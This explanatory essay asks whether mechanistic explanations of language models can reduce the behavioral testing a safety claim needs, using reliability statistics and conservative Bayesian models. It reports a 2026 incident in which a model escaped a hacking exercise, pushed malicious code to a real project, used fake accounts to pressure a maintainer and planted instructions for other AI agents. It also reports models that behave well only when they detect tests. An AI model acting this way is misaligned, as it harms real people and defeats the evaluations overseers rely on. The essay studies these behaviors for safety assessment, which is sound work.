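# Should a mechanistic explanation reduce how much behavioral testing a safety claim needs?

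## What is a safety claim, and how much can behavioral tests alone establish?

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents. Before a company releases one, it usually has to say how safe the model is. Most of what it can say comes from tests in which staff or outside evaluators give the model many tasks and judge the results. Mechanistic interpretability is a separate field that studies the calculations inside the network. Some researchers propose that a credible account of those calculations should also count as evidence of safety, and that a developer who has one should need fewer tests. Whether fewer tests would be justified depends first on how much tests can establish by themselves.

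### The terms, with an example

Suppose a company's assistant keeps customers' addresses, orders and notes in a shared store. The company can't simply block the assistant from reading other people's records, because it needs that access, say for families who share accounts. The company claims that when ordinary customers use the assistant through its app, the assistant will disclose one user's stored data to another at most once in 10,000 requests.

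This is a safety claim, meaning a statement that a model, under stated conditions, will not do a stated harmful thing more often than a stated rate. "The assistant protects privacy" would not qualify because it gives no conditions or rate, so no number of tests could confirm or refute it. The failure probability is the chance that the model does the harmful thing on one randomly drawn use. The company claims that this probability is at most 0.0001. At a million requests a day, that still allows 100 disclosures daily, so the claim is not especially demanding.

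A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's safety case would contain the claim about disclosure, probably several others, and the grounds for each.

Those grounds can come from outside or inside the model. In a behavioral test, a tester gives the model an input or task and judges only what the model says or does. For example, the tester might log in as one customer, ask for another's address, and read the reply. A mechanistic explanation is a causal account of which internal parts of a model produce a behavior, and how. For the assistant, the explanation might be that one group of parts retrieves the owner of a record, another compares the owner with the person asking, and a third suppresses the answer when the two differ.

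Most safety assessments today are behavioral. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) also distinguish behavioral from internal assessment. They judge that "practically all useful assessments are behavioral" because researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough to use them to evaluate safety rigorously.

### Evidence from inside the model

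Internal evidence comes in several grades. The weakest is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces when processing a request. A researcher collects activations from a few thousand requests, half for the customer's own data and half for somebody else's, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. If it succeeds, this shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. A probe's accuracy can also drop on inputs unlike its training examples.

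A feature is a pattern in the activations that seems to represent one concept. Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. Instead, they read the inputs on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "this record belongs to someone else". They can then turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's replies change, a step that probing alone doesn't include.

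A circuit is a small set of the network's parts and connections said to carry out one behavior. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network's internal signals. For example, they might copy the signal for "owner and requester match" from a legitimate request, insert it while the model processes a prying one, and see whether the assistant now discloses the record. If it does, and inserting other signals has no such effect, they have causal evidence for the proposed circuit, at least for the requests they tried.

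The strongest grade of mechanistic explanation is the full algorithm, a description complete enough to derive the model's output for every input in a stated range. Researchers obtain it by working backwards from the network's weights (the fixed numbers that training produces) and checking the description against them. They have done this mainly for small networks that perform one narrow task.

### The arithmetic of clean tests

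Suppose that testers draw *n* requests at random from the use that the claim covers, and see no disclosure. If the true failure probability were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean tests.

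| Claimed failure probability | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

For short chat requests, running 30,000 tests is only a nuisance. Agents are harder to test because a single run may take hours and someone has to build a realistic environment for it. Three hundred runs is a respectable test set for an agent, but even if none of them fail, they only support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate.

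The company usually needs more tests than the table suggests. If the testers' grading catches only 80% of disclosures, it needs 37,500 clean tests. If one disclosure turns up, it needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no second disclosure. A model can also satisfy the claim and still fail the testing. An assistant that discloses once in 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a disclosure. To pass more often than not, it has to be much safer than the claim requires.

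Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. A company that retrains its assistant after every disclosure faces the same difficulty with each new version. Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains in reliability. In data they analyzed from a command and control system, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, so the rare ones remain.

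The paper's best-known result concerns software that has not failed at all. Littlewood and Strigini treat failures as arriving at a constant but unknown rate, and start from an assessor who has no prior knowledge about that rate. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for as long again.

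The same reasoning applies to the assistant, with requests in place of hours. After 30,000 clean tests, there is an even chance of a disclosure within the next 30,000 live requests, which at a million requests a day is the first 43 minutes. The chance of a clean first day is about 3%. This is consistent with the claim, which allows 100 disclosures a day, but it shows that a clean test record is far from guaranteeing that the failure will not happen.

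Very high reliability would take impractically long to establish by testing. An assessor with no prior knowledge must observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before concluding that the system has an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if engineers built such a system, nobody would know it until the system had been used a great deal, and that better statistics would not help because there is too little evidence. They mention that UK nuclear industry guidelines at the time never let designers assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. The assistant example uses the same rate.

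Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody is wholly ignorant about a system they have built, but they argue that debating how to represent ignorance will not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their calculations, an assessor who wants a median of a million hours to failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that the median is a million hours before testing starts. That belief needs a scientific foundation, and a mechanistic explanation is one possible foundation.

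### Getting more out of a small test set

Counting passes and failures discards information, because two replies may both be harmless although the model came close to disclosing the data in one of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model would produce the harmful output for each test query, even when that probability is too low for the output to appear in a handful of samples. The largest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the trend can be fitted on a small set of queries and extended to a large one. The method predicted behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries.

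With this approach, a few thousand test queries to the assistant might support a forecast for a few million live ones, without any account of the model's internal workings. But the extrapolation works only if the rare failures lie on the same curve as the near misses. A fault triggered by one unusual phrase, with no near misses around it, would not show up in the trend. The live queries also have to come from the same source as the test queries.

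Developers have since begun trying to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, has a section on forecasting misaligned behavior (behavior the developer did not intend) by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Tests that start from real traffic should look more like real work than scenarios a tester invents.

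### When tests do not resemble use

All the arithmetic so far holds only if the tests are drawn at random from the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stated the same condition, and added that testers could not use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

Running more tests doesn't fix this if they omit the same kinds of requests. Suppose that 1% of real requests come through family accounts, which no tester thought to try, and that the assistant discloses data in 3% of those. Its failure probability is then at least 3 in 10,000, three times what the company claims, whether the company ran 30,000 tests or 30 million.

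With language models, the mismatch often begins with the format. Many safety tests are in effect questionnaires, in which the tester describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare this with what an agent receives in the actual situation. In their illustration, the model reads in the questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it will. The agent gets a workspace full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and has to work out for itself what matters. It can also run code and send messages, whereas the questionnaire offers two or three options. They concede that their theoretical and empirical cases are both preliminary, and that whether answers predict actions remains an open question. An incident in the summer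 of 2026 provided some unusually direct evidence on that question.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, went outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm followed.

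This happened in several runs. The institute's first incident report, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpts, counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", meaning part of the exercise. One interpretation is that the model attacked because it thought the people weren't real, and would have left them alone had it realized they were. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The team took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting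 or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what was in scope.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 was already stating more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it went on to attack in every sample. When the team also added a section headed "do not attack", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. (So small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

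Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. This is evidence against the comforting interpretation that models attack only when they believe no real person will be harmed. It also shows the limits of questionnaires, since an evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have received the right answer and wrongly concluded that the model would not attack. However, the size of the gap between what models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap. The replay was also a simulation, and the models may have recognized this.

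### Models that recognize a test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Volkswagen similarly fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model can do this without anyone programming it to, since it can infer from odd details that a situation is artificial.

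The institute ran into this problem when it widened its investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer models tried far less often, with Opus 5 at 1%, Mythos 5.1 at 0.3% and Opus 5.5 at zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but mostly because it lacked a practical route.

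The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The team therefore could not tell whether the apparent success of Anthropic's training meant that the newer models had become safer or better at spotting the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

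Evaluation awareness seems to be rising with each release. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main findings in OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra include more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools look inside the model for signs that it recognized a test, even when it never said so. The LessWrong author cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic flagged 43% of audit transcripts as cases where awareness shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior, which one would need to correct a test result.

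In a small experiment, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested models in an environment with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line at the top saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and it covers only one quite artificial environment. If a fivefold effect carried over to the assistant and the company knew its size, 150,000 clean tests could provide as much evidence as 30,000 would without the effect, but in practice the company would not know the size.

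### What counts against the worry

However, evaluation awareness need not change behavior much. The older Fable model, for example, hardly reacted to being told outright that it was in a test. OpenAI similarly says that metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about the grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, "does not in itself cause harm". It still thinks metagaming is worth studying because a model would need it to get around safeguards.

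Models may also fail to recognize a better test as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a simulated deployment that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data. That was in April, and the models have changed since. In 89% of its runs in the institute's hacking scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same statement in 24% of runs, and the other six models in fewer than 10%.

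The tests did find the problem. Mythos 5 misbehaved in front of its evaluators, first on the live internet and then again in simulation. A model that knows it is in a simulation can even look worse than it is, if it attacks targets it correctly believes are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because telling the model in the replay that its target was real made so little difference.

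Clean results are more open to doubt. OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra card within a week of publication to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It is hard to say how much to discount such results. Suppose that recognizing the test shaped the model's choice in 43% of the assistant's tests, and that those tests provide no information. The company's 30,000 clean tests then count as 17,100, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,700. More tests would fix this if recognition were random, but it probably isn't. A request that invites the assistant to leak a stranger's address looks more like a test than a request for tomorrow's delivery time does, so the tests the model fails to recognize may be mostly those in which it had little opportunity to fail.

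## How does a credible explanation lower the number of tests in Bayesian terms?

Unlike Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who started with no knowledge of the failure rate, an assessor with a mechanistic explanation starts with a reason to think that the failure can't happen at all. If the assistant's ownership check governs every reply, the assistant will never disclose anyone's data, however many requests it receives. To combine such a belief with test results, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing (the prior), then uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities after testing (the posterior).

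### The fault-freeness model

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out how to do this for safety-critical software. Developers of such software usually offer evidence about how they built it, such as inspections and formal proofs. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that nobody has a scientific basis for converting this evidence into a failure rate of, say, 1 in 10,000. The evidence can more naturally support a belief that the software has no relevant faults, because that is what the inspections and proofs are meant to ensure. Similarly, a mechanistic explanation doesn't give a failure rate, but it may give a reason why the failure never occurs.

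The model therefore begins with the probability of fault-freeness, P, which is the probability before testing that the failure in question never happens in the stated conditions. The confidence that P provides does not fall as the system is used more. To be 90% sure that a system will get through 10,000 demands without failing, an assessor must either show a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per demand or have a P of 0.9. For a million demands, the failure probability must be a hundred times lower, but a P of 0.9 is still enough.

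But P does not measure how often the software would fail if it did have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that is 90% likely to have no catastrophic fault, but would fail on 1% of flights if it had one. Few people would accept that risk. The tests address the remaining 10% chance that the software has such a fault.

In the simplest version of the prior, the assessor puts probability P on a failure probability of zero, and the remaining 1 − P on a single unknown value *q*. A fault-free assistant passes every test. A faulty one passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the assistant is faulty after *n* clean tests is

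(1 − P)(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

Multiplying this by *q* gives the expected failure probability on the next use.

### Why the worst fault is a middling one

Nobody knows *q*. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply it, because people tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use whichever *q* gives the most pessimistic prediction. This is conservative Bayesian inference, which updates on test results from the worst prior that fits the few beliefs an assessor can justify. They need to consider only priors that put all of the remaining probability on a single value of *q*, because they prove that for any prior that spreads it out, some single value gives a prediction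 at least as pessimistic.

The worst *q* is not very high, as the table shows for P = 0.5 and 2,785 clean tests.

| Failure probability if faulty (*q*) | Chance of passing all 2,785 tests | Probability still faulty | Expected failure probability on next use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 6% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1 in 2,200 | 28% | 22% | 1 in 10,000 |
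| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 43% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 49% | 1 in 200,000 |

If a faulty assistant discloses data once in 100 requests, the tests would almost certainly have caught it, so a clean run leaves little risk of such a fault. If it discloses data once in 100,000 requests, the tests can't detect the fault, but the fault also adds little risk to any one request. The worst fault has a rate between these two, low enough to have a fair chance of escaping the tests but high enough to matter afterwards.

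A prior can therefore look pessimistic and still lead to an optimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor with P = 0.5 claims to know nothing more and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1. This seems very cautious, since it implies that a faulty assistant fails on half of all requests on average. Yet only 98 clean tests lower the expected failure probability to 1 in 10,000, compared with 2,785 in the worst case. Most of the evenly spread probability sits on high failure rates, which a few dozen clean tests rule out, so nearly all of it shifts to a failure rate of zero. Strigini and Povyakalo call such conservatism deceptive. In their view, an assessor with good reasons for a particular prior should use it, but comparing it with the worst case shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

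### The number of tests

The worst *q* has a simple formula. For small *q*, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*nq*). Writing *x* for *nq*, the expected failure probability is largest when

(*x* − 1)eˣ = (1 − P)/P

Dividing both sides by e puts this in the form *w*eʷ = *y*, with *w* = *x* − 1. The Lambert function, W(*y*), is by definition the number *w* that solves such an equation. Substituting back gives

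worst-case expected failure probability ≈ W((1 − P)/(eP)) / *n*

For a target of 1 in 10,000, the assessor therefore needs 10,000 × W((1 − P)/(eP)) clean tests. With P = 0.5, W(1/e) is 0.2785, which gives the 2,785 tests above.

The next table also gives the number of tests needed to meet a different standard, under which the assessor must be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

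| Probability of fault-freeness (P) | Clean tests for an expected failure probability of 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods, no P | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 51,400 |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 29,400 |
| 0.9 | 390 | 7,500 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 0 |

(The first row uses an evenly spread prior for the expected value and the rule of three for the 95% bound.)

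The two standards can disagree sharply because an expected value is an average. With P = 0.5 and 2,785 clean tests, the average is 1 in 10,000, but in the worst case there is still a 22% chance that the assistant discloses data once in 2,200 requests, more than four times the permitted rate. That chance is too high for an assessor who wants 95% confidence. With P = 0.95, the second standard is the less demanding one. It requires no tests because the assessor is already 95% sure, even though the assistant might fail on every request in the remaining 5% of cases. The expected-value standard still requires 190 tests because the average reflects how bad those cases could be.

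The company's claim about the assistant sets a limit on a rate, so the 95% standard is closer to what the company asserts. An explanation also reduces testing much less under that standard. Compared with the standard methods, the expected-value calculation saves tests once P exceeds about 0.12, while the 95% calculation saves none until P reaches about 0.49. At P = 0.5, the same explanation saves the company 72% of its tests if the regulator has chosen the expected-value standard, but only 2% if it has chosen the 95% standard.

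Mixing the two standards is also dangerous, because each has its own worst prior. Suppose the company with P = 0.5 uses the worst prior for the expected value to calculate its confidence in the claim. After 12,785 clean tests, the worst *q* drops to 1 in 10,000, and the company would seem to be 100% sure that its claim is true. The correct worst case at that point gives only 78% confidence.

P helps most with a third standard, the chance of no failures over some period. After 30,000 tests without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's assessor had a 3% chance of seeing no failures in a first day of a million requests. With P = 0.5 the worst-case chance is about 54%, and with P = 0.9 it is about 91%. These figures fall towards P as the period lengthens, but never below it.

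Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that developers can build confidence in stages. When a regulator certifies the first few aircraft of a type, it needs confidence only about the first six months, not the type's whole life. Six months without failure then support a prediction about a larger fleet. The company could likewise release its assistant to a few thousand customers and expand from there. This works only if someone would notice a disclosure. Unlike an aircraft crash, a disclosure could go undetected, because a customer who receives a stranger's address may not report it.

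### Miles for self-driving cars

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The assessor sets a very low rate of fatal accidents as an engineering goal and states how confident they are that the car already meets it, without having to believe that perfection is possible. The theorem identifies the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. For a record without fatalities, that prior puts probability equal to the stated confidence exactly at the goal, and the remaining probability at the limit that the assessor wants to rule out.

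A RAND Corporation study used classical statistics to calculate that a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A Bayesian assessor who was already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million. So a cautious Bayesian with weak prior knowledge asks for more evidence than a classical statistician who ignores prior knowledge.

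The 90% is an illustration. Zhao and colleagues propose to base such confidence on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, rather than on an understanding of the car's neural networks. Engineers can build these backups without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. An explanation of a language model would have to justify the same confidence in a much more complex system.

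They also consider a developer who updates the car after the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If the developer is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million further miles. If the developer is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The old record is evidence about the new version only if the new version is no worse, so a one-in-five doubt about that greatly weakens the evidence. AI companies retrain their models often, and an explanation of last month's assistant would be weaker evidence about the current one for the same reason.

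### What P has to include

Suppose researchers are 90% sure they have correctly identified how the assistant withholds other people's data. P is the probability that the assistant never discloses the data, which a correct account of one mechanism doesn't guarantee. So the researchers' 90% confidence in their account doesn't justify setting P = 0.9 and running 390 tests.

The account must also cover every route to failure. The mechanism may work perfectly when a customer asks for somebody's address, and play no part when the assistant summarizes recent orders or passes a record to another program. And the account must still hold in use, where conversations are longer and customers write in languages that the researchers never tried. If the assessor gives 80% to coverage, assuming that the account is correct, and 90% to its holding in use, assuming both of the others, then

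P = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

The expected-value target now requires about 1,700 tests instead of 390, and the 95% standard requires about 23,300 instead of 7,500. If P is the product of three equal factors, each must be about 97% for P to reach 0.9, and about 99.7% for P to reach 0.99.

Safety cases in general have this problem. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in that part, each component needed about 99.3% confidence, which they expect to be extremely difficult to achieve. They calculated this both by multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent, and by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from one, which gives a lower limit. If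 the assessor had judged the assistant's three factors separately, without knowing how they depend on each other, the doubts would add up to 0.4 (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1), so P could be as low as 0.6 and meeting the expected-value target would take 2,000 tests.

However, the assistant might be fault-free even if the explanation is wrong, for reasons nobody has found. If the assessor thinks this would be true in 30% of the cases where the explanation is wrong, P rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and the number of tests falls to about 1,100. But the 30% figure also needs evidence, which the explanation can't provide.

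An explanation that supports a failure rate close to zero, instead of exactly zero, barely changes the number of tests needed. A stricter reader may object that P should be zero, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and hardly any output is strictly impossible. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for this with quasi-fault-freeness, a failure probability so close to zero that it makes no practical difference. If the explanation supports a rate of at most 1 in a million, the 95% standard requires only about 1% more tests than if it supports zero. However, the company can then no longer claim a rate below 1 in a million, since Zhao and colleagues show that no amount of failure-free testing can support a limit below the engineering goal.

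### Where P can come from

In the worst case, it is nearly impossible to derive P from the tests themselves, even though the result depends heavily on it. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) considers an assessor who starts with P = 0.5 and believes there is only a 1% chance that the failure probability is above 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests, P has risen to 0.505. Even infinitely many clean tests would not raise it further, because a perfect system and one with a minute failure rate produce the same results.

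They think this is too pessimistic for a reasonable assessor, who would not concentrate belief on a few exact failure rates. When they restrict the prior to smooth curves with a single peak, the same 100,000 tests raise P to about 0.96. So the tests can support a high P, but only if the assessor is willing to make assumptions about the prior's shape.

The prior can instead come from a track record. In the self-driving paper, Zhao and colleagues advise basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved sound after long use. They would then lower that figure somewhat to be cautious about the data. Rushby and colleagues frame the question for a certifier in much the same way, asking how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives might ever fail because of the flaws those objectives are meant to exclude.

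For mechanistic explanations, the relevant history would be earlier models whose mechanisms researchers had explained by the same methods and to the same standard, and which had then been used enough to show whether the failure ever occurred. A short record would justify little confidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior, ten successes in ten cases give a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, that the next one succeeds. Reaching 0.99 would take 98 successes in a row. These figures are on the high side because they count each earlier model as fault-free, when researchers can know at most that it hasn't failed yet.

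*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) takes that uncertainty into account. In a simplified example, an assessor has a 5% doubt that a development process produces perfect systems at least 90% of the time. Ten earlier systems that each passed 10,000 tests reduce the doubt to about 2%. Raising the number of tests to a million per system makes almost no difference, but fifty earlier systems that each passed 10,000 tests reduce the doubt to 0.05%. An interpretability team would therefore learn more about its methods by explaining fifty models than by explaining ten and testing them exhaustively, although explaining a model takes far more work than running another test.

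The same paper warns assessors against committing to too little. If they state only the 5% doubt about the process, then in the worst case they learn nothing from the earlier systems. The example works because the assessor also states a 10% doubt that the process reaches 99%. Conservative inference still requires judgment, and one wrong judgment about P can undo the method's advantage.

### One failure cancels the credit

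A fault-free assistant never discloses data, so a single disclosure reduces P to zero. All the remaining probability is then on *q*. Because the assessor never justified any belief about *q*, the worst case is that the assistant fails almost every time. The company that planned to run 390 tests can no longer use the explanation and needs the 47,000 tests from the classical calculation.

Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility an advantage. When a product reputed to be free of design faults has a possible design failure, its maker normally withdraws it and looks for the cause. The maker then repairs the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior, or shows that the failure had another cause or that the fault is rare enough to tolerate. In each case the original argument no longer applies. This seems right for explanations too. A disclosure shows that the explanation was wrong,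 that it missed a route, or that it didn't hold under the test conditions, and passing more tests won't fix any of these problems.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the 2013 model to any number of observed failures and let the assessor state how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. They confirm that in the 2013 model, which is a special case of theirs, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many successes come before or after it. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for further beliefs, in particular that the software is very likely to be reliable even if it isn't perfect. An explanation that supports only the claim that the software never fails doesn't provide that evidence.

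Their figures also show how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. To be 99% sure of 46 further successes, an assessor with an evenly spread prior needs 4,602 demands without failure. An assessor who commits only to three pieces of that prior, and assumes the worst about everything else, needs 46,861. If there is one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. In the self-driving case, the engineering goal allows a tiny failure rate, so a fatality doesn't destroy the prior belief. But for an assessor with 90% prior confidence who wants to show a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles, one fatality raises the required distance from about 190 million miles to 3.9 billion.

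All of these calculations assume that test outcomes are independent of one another, given the failure probability. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results showing that even small departures from this assumption can have a significant effect. The calculations also treat the explanation and the tests as separate evidence, but the two may not be separate if researchers found the mechanism by studying the same kinds of requests that the tests use.

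### When clean tests are worthless

So far, we have assumed that a faulty assistant has some chance of failing each test. A faulty model that recognizes every test and behaves well only during tests has no such chance. It passes *n* tests with probability 1, as a fault-free model does, so by Bayes' theorem the passed tests leave P unchanged. If P is 0.9 and a faulty model discloses data in 1% of real requests, the expected failure probability in use is 1 in 1,000, whether the company has run 30 tests or 30 million. If nothing limits how often the faulty model fails in use, P has to be at least 0.9999 to meet the target.

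Such a model matters even if the assessor thinks it unlikely. Suppose the assistant is fault-free with probability 0.9, has an ordinary fault with probability 0.09, and with probability 0.01 behaves well only in tests and discloses data in one real request out of 50. The last possibility alone adds 2 in 10,000 to the expected failure probability, twice the permitted rate. Clean tests gradually rule out the ordinary faults, which raises this contribution slightly, to 2.2 in 10,000.

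Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves the limiting case in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two models behave identically in everything the evaluator can observe during testing, every possible set of results has the same probability under both. No rule for judging the results can then tell the models apart, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation, and its behavior changed when the prompt only implied one. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce test-dependent behavior, but not that any released model behaves this way.

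Real models recognize some tests and miss others. Santos-Grueiro shows that such a model's behavior can differ between testing and use only to the extent that its inputs reveal which of the two it is in. If a model can tell tests from real use 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, its failure rates in the two settings may differ by up to 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 1 in 10,000 would require the model to be right at most 50.005% of the time. More realistic tests can therefore rule out large differences in behavior, but can hardly rule out the small ones on which the company's claim depends.

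In the limiting case, P can change only through evidence from outside the tests. Santos-Grueiro mentions mechanistic interpretability as a possible source of such evidence, but considers it an open problem to show that particular internal features reflect robustly good behavior rather than behavior that appears only under evaluation.

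## When do an explanation and a test count as separate evidence?

Clean test results can't expose a model that behaves well only when tested, so a developer has good reason to look for another kind of evidence. Safety engineers have long given this advice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes Google DeepMind for relying almost exclusively on behavioral tests, where traditional safety engineering would add formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. A British defense standard once recommended backing each safety claim with two diverse arguments. But *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, notes that the standard gave no guidance on how much confidence the combination justifies. That confidence depends on how likely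 it is that both arguments are wrong.

### When doubts can be multiplied

Suppose an explanation alone gives the company 90% confidence in its claim, and tests alone also give it 90%. The company can multiply the two 10% doubts and report 99% confidence only if learning that one argument is wrong would leave the doubt about the other at 10%. If learning this would raise that doubt to 50%, there is a 5% chance that both arguments are wrong, and the company can claim only 95% confidence.

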